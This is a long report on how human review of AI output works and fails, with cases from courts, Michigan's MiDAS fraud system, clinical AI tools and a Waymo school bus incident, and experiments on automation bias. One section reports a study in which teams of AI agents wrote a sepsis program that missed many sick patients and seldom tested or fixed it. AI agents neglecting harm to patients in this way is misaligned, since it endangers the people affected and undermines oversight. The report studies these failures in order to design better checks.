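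These are the judges' own accounts, and an accidental early release is less embarrassing than a failed review. If the accounts are accurate, nobody knows how many of the errors the normal reviews would have caught. Invented quotations should be among the easier errors to catch, since a clerk only has to open the cited decision and look for the words. A misleading summary of a long record would be harder to spot.

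A model that quoted accurately would have prevented most of the mistakes that the lawyers found. The two courts would still have issued unfinished drafts, and the lawyers might have taken longer to notice because the drafts would have contained fewer glaring errors. If the chambers had held the drafts until the reviews were complete, a clerk might have fixed the false quotations in an afternoon. In the benefits agency's terms, the judges' staff had a draft, but it went through the filing system as an automatic decision.

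The judges' remedies only partly address this. Neals, who had previously told staff in person not to use generative AI for research or drafting, has now put the ban in writing and strengthened his reviews. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and his staff must print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final version. Attaching the cases helps reviewers check claims against their sources without having to search for them. But in both chambers the immediate failure was that somebody could file an unreviewed draft, and neither judge describes a barrier that would now prevent this, such as a filing system that requires a reviewer's sign-off.

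The courts' national guidance also focuses on the people who use the tools. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) issued interim advice on 31 July recommending that users independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. It also warns against delegating decisions to AI, which neither judge had meant to do.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

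In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. MiDAS was much older than today's language models and had a narrower job, but the agency intended it to decide cases. It identified suspicious claims and, in many cases, also determined that they were fraudulent without staff examining the case. The agency then stopped people's benefits and demanded money from them.

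Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state later reviewed 22,427 cases the computer had decided by itself and found that 93% of the fraud findings, almost 20,900, were wrong. That rate applies to the reviewed fraud findings, not to all the claims the agency handled.

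Findings were also often wrong in cases where staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 of roughly 28,000 such cases. The agency upheld 7,582 findings and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Staff may have dealt with a different mix of cases, so the difference between 93% and 47.5% cannot be treated as the benefit of involving people.

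Poor information explains many of the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, so that the system often accused people without all the facts it needed. In the cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals concerned quarterly wages, which the agency had averaged. Averaging can make an honest claimant look dishonest. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job has an average wage of $500 a week, and so appears to have been earning while claiming benefit. A staff member who saw only the average would have made the same mistake as the system.

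A better system would probably have prevented more harm in Michigan than in the other two cases. With complete data and week-by-week wages, MiDAS would presumably have accused far fewer people. Even with the bad flags it had, the agency could have prevented most of the damage by treating each flag as a reason to ask the claimant and the employer for weekly records. A false flag would then have required only a letter and some staff time, and the claimant would have kept their benefit while the agency investigated. The agency would also have needed to avoid treating an unanswered letter as an admission, since it would then have been deciding cases by the lack of a reply rather than by evidence.

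Staffing such inquiries looks feasible. The 22,427 cases that the state reviewed arose over about 22 months, or roughly 1,000 a month. At an hour per case, the agency would have needed about seven full-time staff. It had spent $47 million on the system. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that they waited nearly nine years for a further settlement of $20 million.

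The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. That removed the most dangerous use of the flags, but the 47.5% reversal rate is a reason to ask what information the staff had. Caseworkers can check whether an accusation is true if they have the weekly wages, but they can do little more than approve it if they have only the quarterly average.

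## Where checks are placed and who is assigned to them

An organisation that wants people to check an AI system has to decide when they check, which cases they see, whether they form their own view before reading the AI's answer, and who must act on what they find. Most trials in this area compare people who have an AI tool with people who do not, which can show that the tool and its workflow help together, but not that the check is in the best place. Testing the placement requires keeping the AI the same and varying the workflow, which few researchers have done.

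### Before or after the action

Checking a decision before it takes effect can prevent harm, but it delays every case, including the large majority that are correct. Checking afterwards delays nobody, and the checker may know more by then, for example because a claimant has phoned to complain, but it can only limit or repair the damage. The housing benefit agency could reasonably check small increases after they take effect, since it can recover an overpayment of £10 from the next payment. It has good reason to check a decision to end someone's payment before the payment stops, because a claimant who loses a tenancy may not get it back.

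A check that runs before an action can still come too late if the person being checked has already told someone the decision. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model reads the clinician's notes during a visit and points out possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, before they had a test or took a drug. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Penda instead ran the check when the clinician finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and clicked elsewhere. A caseworker who has already phoned a claimant with the new amount would probably be just as reluctant to reopen the calculation.

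### Every case, a sample or the uncertain ones

Reviewing every case gives people a chance to catch every error, but leaves them less attention for each one. Coding tools that ask the user to approve each command work this way, and so does the agency, where caseworkers read 10,000 drafts a day and catch 140 of the 200 wrong ones. Suppose software instead sends them only the 2,000 drafts the model is least certain about, so they can spend five times as long on each. If those drafts include 150 of the 200 wrong ones and the caseworkers catch 90% of them, they will stop 135, almost as many as before, and will delay or spoil far fewer good letters.

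But the other 50 errors will go out without any human check. The result also depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. If the 2,000 drafts contain only 60 of the errors, the caseworkers will stop 54 and 146 errors will go out.

A random sample prevents very little harm directly. If an analyst reads 100 of the day's letters, on average two will be wrong. But the sample gives the agency a fair estimate of its error rate, which a review of only the uncertain drafts cannot provide. If the agency checks only those, a new kind of mistake could continue in high-confidence drafts for a long time. It therefore makes sense to combine selective review with a small random sample of everything else.

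### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Agarwal and colleagues offer a method for deciding which cases to automate and which to give to people. It starts with an AI estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, which they call *x*. The estimate must be calibrated, meaning that among all cases with an estimate of 80%, the answer really is yes in 80%. The designer then shows people the estimates and records how often they decide correctly at each value of *x*. This accuracy is *V*(*x*). Software that simply picks the likelier answer will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If each case goes to whoever does better at that level of confidence, then

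best accuracy at *x* = the largest of *V*(*x*), *x* and 1 − *x*

The method doesn't require a theory of why people trust or ignore the AI, because *V*(*x*) already includes their biases and any loss of effort. In the fact-checking experiment, the first stage gave these figures for three values of *x*:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of software alone | Accuracy of people who see the estimate |
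|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain, but this reduced their accuracy only modestly. Overconfidence in their own information was a larger problem. Statements that participants rated as definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Other groups may have different biases, since an earlier experiment found that radiologists gave too little weight to information from AI.

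In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried the five ways of dividing the work. The AI was the same in all five, which makes this one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of workflow. Accuracy was 68.9% when people decided every case without the AI's help, 72.3% when they saw its estimate, and 72.5% when they saw a version of the estimate with only three levels, like a traffic light. When software decided the cases where the AI was confident and people decided the rest with the estimate in view, accuracy was 74.9%. Hiding the estimate from people in this last arrangement gave 74.7%, not a significant difference.

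Once software had decided the cases where the AI was confident, showing people the AI's view on the remaining cases barely affected accuracy. An organisation that wants independent judgements on its hard cases may therefore be able to hide the AI's estimate with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the participants were members of the public checking statements from Wikipedia, and a caseworker may benefit more from seeing the estimate of a model that has read a long file.

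The recommendation can fail badly if the AI's confidence is misleading. Suppose the agency's model gives 90% confidence to its answers about complicated tenancies but is right only 60% of the time, while caseworkers are right 75% of the time. Following the recommendation would automate these cases and lower their accuracy by 15 percentage points. With enough cases whose answers are known, a designer can correct the confidence estimates, as Agarwal and colleagues did with GPT-4o's raw scores. But the correction has to be made for the groups that matter, because a model can be right in 90% of all the cases to which it gives 90% confidence and still be much worse on the few complicated tenancies among them. A change in the rules could also make last year's correction inaccurate.

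The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, not on which cases have that probability. This is unlikely to hold if people and the AI know much the same things. Suppose they know exactly the same things, and the designer hides the AI's estimates and tells people only that half of all statements are true. People will get everything right if the AI is certain about every statement, but can only guess if it is unsure about every statement, even though they are shown the same 50% probability in both situations. In the experiment, people's judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's, and the resulting error was small. People working without AI did slightly better than the first stage had predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them. A caseworker who reads the model's summary instead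 of the claimant's letter would share far more of the model's information, so the assumption is less likely to hold there.

When the model changes, the division of labour between people and software must also change. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, the share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the mixed design's advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. An organisation that kept the old division would pay people to make many decisions that the software now makes better.

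### Moving the second reader in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested selective review on real patients, but radiologists still made the final decision on every mammogram. The AI determined whether one radiologist would read it or the standard two. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI system scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Images that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one.

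The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93.

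AusDoc's 12% is the difference between those two rates, but the trial did not establish a reduction. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They do rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

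This is strong evidence that a screening programme can remove the second reader from most scans without a large loss of safety, provided it uses this AI and one radiologist still reads every scan. It is weaker evidence about where to place the second reader, because the AI also helped radiologists detect cancers in the images and so may have improved the first reading. A third group of women, with AI support and two radiologists for everyone, would have helped to separate that effect from the effect of choosing who got a second reading.

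### Before or after seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who form a view before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. If they see the answer first, they may stay too close to it (anchoring), but they may also save time and consider possibilities they would not have thought of. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

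Researchers asked 70 US doctors, almost all specialists in internal medicine, to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed the same cases. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to one of two groups. In one, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also compare the doctor's analysis with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

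Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. This gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. That result was statistically significant, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points, so it would be unwise to redesign a hospital's workflow around it.

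The result still gives some reason to doubt the common advice that people should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This may be because the AI was better at these cases. It scored 87% alone, while the doctors in the second group scored 75% before they saw its analysis. When the AI is usually right, a person who starts from its answer has fewer errors to correct. The advice may work better where the AI is weaker, or where people have information it lacks. Seeing the AI's analysis second could also do harm, as scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw it but fell in 12, or about 8%.

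The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers in the second group, where doctors pasted them into the system together with the case. In a later analysis of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it was instructed to ignore them. A hospital could avoid this by having the software get the AI's analysis before giving it the doctor's answers, and show the analysis to the doctor only after the doctor has answered, so that both work independently.

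A third possibility is to show the AI's suggestions while the person is still working. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with conditions chosen to be hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI system listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. Consultations with AI took 10.7% longer.

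There was also a sign of overreliance. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time. In the other consultations, where the system ran unseen, doctors still agreed with its wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms had misled them. Seeing the suggestion might explain the 17-point difference, but the difference could also be due to chance (P = .09).

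Cusacovich and colleagues compared AI with no AI, so their experiment cannot show whether doctors would copy fewer mistakes if the AI's suggestions appeared only at the end. The doctors without AI also had no reference works or search engine, which probably makes the tool look more useful than it would be in ordinary practice. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

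### Getting people to act on a warning

A well-placed warning still does nothing if people dismiss it. Clinicians had to press a button to use Penda's first language model tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically on every visit. A green tick means the model found no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can then carry on without changing anything.

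In early tests, the tool gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. Clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to avoid them, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It kept red warnings for missing vital signs, such as temperature. Penda added the green tick late, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

Penda then randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. For clinicians without it, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given, so Penda could calculate a "left in red" rate for both groups, the share of visits that ended with at least one problem still red.

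At first the tool made little difference to the left-in-red rate, which was 35–40% in both groups. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound, so it focused on the clinicians. A respected colleague in each clinic coached the others. Managers told clinicians how their own rate compared with their peers', which surprised many of them. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient left to collect medicine. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

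Clinical errors followed a similar pattern. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the next seven weeks, with coaching, they made 12.7% fewer. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a better workflow seems to have roughly tripled its benefit.

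The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Penda assigned the tool at random but coached everyone who had it, so the before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of practice and software improvements. During the first month, for example, engineers had to fix long delays that made many warnings arrive too late. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. The raters saw only the notes, and some clinicians may have learned to write better notes without treating patients much better. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

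*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of the same tool that measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

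This time clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The missing coaching may not explain the disappointing result, because the two studies measured different outcomes. The first study counted errors in notes, while the second counted failed treatments, which also depend on much that happens outside the clinic. Even in the first study, patients of clinicians with the tool were not significantly more likely to feel better eight days later. Both studies randomly compared AI with no AI, so neither isolated the effect of coaching. To measure that effect, Penda would have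 to give the tool to every clinician and coach a random half of them.

The first study also suggests that organisations that review only the cases an AI flags could miss many errors. The independent doctors found treatment errors in 68.1% of the visits they rated where the final treatment warning was red, and in 33.6% of those where it was green. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, the colours were much more useful for ranking visits by risk than for ruling out errors.

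### Who has to act

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people who share a task to leave problems to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with access to files and software.

In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data they had, so the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

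The teams' programs often missed many more sepsis cases than a single agent's. The share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 and 5 points lower with two other models. The agents in a team mostly kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to run the finished program on patient data. As a result, they less often discovered that it was sending sick patients home, and they were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did.

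Across all the models, a single agent did 24 points better than a team on average. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 4 points. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not vary those three behaviours directly. They also used another model to identify the behaviours in the agents' records, and that model had already been given the number of patients each program had missed.

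The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either, nor did requiring programmers to refer concerns to the manager.

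Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, helped more. This worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification, which the manager gave to all the programmers before they started. The specification alone barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of it.

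The results were less clear in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents ranged from 3 to 17 points and was smallest for Mythos Preview. Differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Combining a lead and a document was again the most reliable remedy, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. Higher safety scores also had drawbacks in both tasks. For example, a program that caught more sepsis cases treated more patients and cost more.

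The experiment isolates the effect of how the work was organised, because the model was the same whether it worked alone or in a team. It tested AI agents rather than caseworkers, so it cannot show how a human team would behave. It also raises the question of whether anyone in a workflow with several reviewers is responsible for the final result as well as for their own step. At the benefits agency, a named person could take responsibility for keeping posted letters in line with actual payments, but would need the authority to stop letters going out and to have the payments software changed.

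## Whether human reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can catch an error only if something besides the AI's output shows that the output is wrong. Suppose the benefits agency's model drafts a letter that cuts a claimant's payment because they now earn £900 a month. The caseworker can check the £900 if the payslip is also on the screen. With only the letter, the caseworker can judge whether it is clear and whether £900 sounds plausible, but will probably approve most wrong figures because they look just like right ones.

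The caseworker also needs to know the rules well enough to notice, for example, that the payslip includes a one-off bonus that does not count. They need time to open the payslip and do the sum, and authority to change the letter without persuading a manager. Correcting the model must also not leave them worse off than agreeing with it. An agency that ranks caseworkers by letters per hour penalises every correction, even if its handbook encourages corrections.

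In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. A hospital that questions its doctors only when they override the AI gives them a good reason to agree with it.

Reviewers can still miss errors when an organisation meets all these conditions. In several experiments, participants approved many wrong answers even though they had the evidence in front of them and nothing to lose by disagreeing.

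### Automation bias

One reason is automation bias, which means accepting automated output despite contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong form. A caseworker who approves the letter without opening the payslip shows the weak form. A caseworker who opens it, sees £600 and approves the £900 anyway shows the strong form, perhaps because they assume the system has information they don't. Putting the payslip next to the letter might help the first caseworker, but not the second, who has already read it.

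Automation bias can lead people to do something wrong because a system prompted them (an error of commission) or to overlook something because it did not (an error of omission). Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Of those pilots, 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes of Ford cars equipped with BlueCruise, a system that partly automates driving.

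A reviewer who has no contrary evidence, or no time to look at it, is not showing automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from their definition, even if the contrary evidence was technically available. An organisation that wrongly blames a missed error on automation bias may retrain caseworkers when it should have hired more of them.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

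In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were right. For about half of the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and asked the teachers what mark the exercise deserved.

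When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they believed AI had. The difference was about 14%, or 22% (0.30 points) after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the 5 was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

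The label seems to have mattered less than the presence of a mark. Teachers who counted the right answers would have reached the fair mark, and those who left the 5 alone would have been 3 points out. Even when teachers thought a colleague had been too harsh, their marks were on average nearly 1.5 points from the fair one. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise from scratch, so some of this gap may reflect teachers weighing answers differently. But if an agency replaced its AI drafts with drafts by junior staff, its reviewers would probably still miss many errors. Sánchez describes a similar result for doctors, whose accuracy fell about equally whether they thought the same wrong advice came from an AI system or a human expert.

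It is unclear why the AI label made a difference only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. However, the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents this as a warning that the teachers keenest to adopt AI may be the least likely to catch its errors. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

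Goulas and colleagues tested whether teachers would overrule a mark much more than whether they could find a mistake, because the list of right and wrong answers made the fair mark easy to work out. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find mistakes. It asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

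Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

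Because of these differences, the catch rate can fall when a model improves, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose the agency's 200 daily errors consist of 50 swapped digits, 50 figures from the wrong year and 100 misread rules. At the catch rates from the experiment, caseworkers would stop about 110 of the errors and miss about 90. If a better model made only the 100 rule errors, caseworkers would stop 31 and miss 69. Total errors would fall by half, but the number reaching claimants would fall by only about a quarter.

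Beck and colleagues also found that people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures too. This finding alone is not a good reason to recruit sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so suspicion was usually justified. At the benefits agency, where 98% of drafts are correct, the same person might fix some bad letters but spoil many more good ones.

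The largest effects come from an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

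Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real screening because the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Experience also protected radiologists better in another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI marked something that was not an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as clear fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment is weak evidence that experts are immune.

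People also overlook things because an AI has not pointed them out. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time, which suggests the weak form of automation bias. Even so, radiologists in the Swedish trial of selective second reading found a larger share of cancers with AI, so the gain on cancers the system flagged apparently outweighed any loss on those it missed.

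### Too little trust and too much

Other evidence suggests that people rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimates of how likely each abnormality was. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's when they saw them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI's estimates were close to certain and fell when the estimates were uncertain. It also fell in cases where the radiologists, on their own, would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

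To explain this pattern, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined their own view with the AI's:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds before

Odds are the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and taking logarithms makes it possible to add independent pieces of evidence. A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only the evidence that was new to them. In the version of the equation that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. They also treated it as entirely independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

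Together, these two mistakes explain how someone can underuse good advice on average and still approve an error. Suppose a caseworker reads a smudged payslip and thinks there is a 60% chance that the income figure in a draft is wrong. The AI's confidence, taken at face value, is evidence of 19 to 1 that the figure is right. If the AI has separate information, such as a message from the employer, the caseworker should lower the chance of an error to 7%. A caseworker who gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its weight will lower it only to a little over 40%, which is much too high. But if the AI has only read the same smudged payslip in the same way, its confidence adds nothing, and the caseworker should stay at 60% and reject the figure. A caseworker who still gives the AI's confidence a quarter of its weight will move to a little over 40% and approve the figure.

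An average score for trust can hide both missed errors and needless changes, even without overlapping evidence. A caseworker who gets 100 drafts, 5 of them wrong, might needlessly change 10 good ones and approve 3 bad ones. The caseworker changes 12 drafts when only 5 are wrong, so by this measure they trust the AI too little, even though three claimants will receive wrong letters.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI. Newer work with language models fits this pattern. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks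 and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 alone diagnosed cases more accurately than any of the groups of radiologists it assisted. The models in these experiments are now old, and a stronger model would probably widen the gap.

Reviewers can still be useful despite such averages, because they can contribute information that the AI lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. Likewise, a caseworker who has read the claimant's earlier letters should be more useful to the benefits agency than one who sees only the model's inputs.

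### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty self-driving Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

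The car had responded correctly until the remote assistant answered, so in this case the human check introduced the error. This was not automation bias, because the software had only sent a question and had not proposed a wrong answer. If anything, the software relied too heavily on the person. NTSB describes remote assistance as information or advice to the vehicle, so the automated system still made the driving decision.

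In its preliminary account, published in March, the NTSB did not explain why the assistant got it wrong or describe what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer or how Waymo had trained them. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus by then, which may have made its signals look inactive, but that is a guess. The right remedy, such as sharper video or more time to answer, depends on what caused the error.

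The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Human mistakes may explain only some of the school bus violations. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a fault in the software. Cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said that it had updated all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. But according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the violations NHTSA knows of happened after the update, and on 9 November 2026 it opened a review of whether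 the update had worked.

Software that recognised the signals reliably would not have needed an assistant's answer. Waymo could also have made a wrong answer less dangerous without improving the software's vision, for instance by asking a second assistant whenever the first says a possible school bus is inactive. The car would then wait a little longer behind some parked buses. A second assistant would help much less if both saw the same poor picture.

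### Helping reviewers catch more

One way to help reviewers is to show them the AI's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

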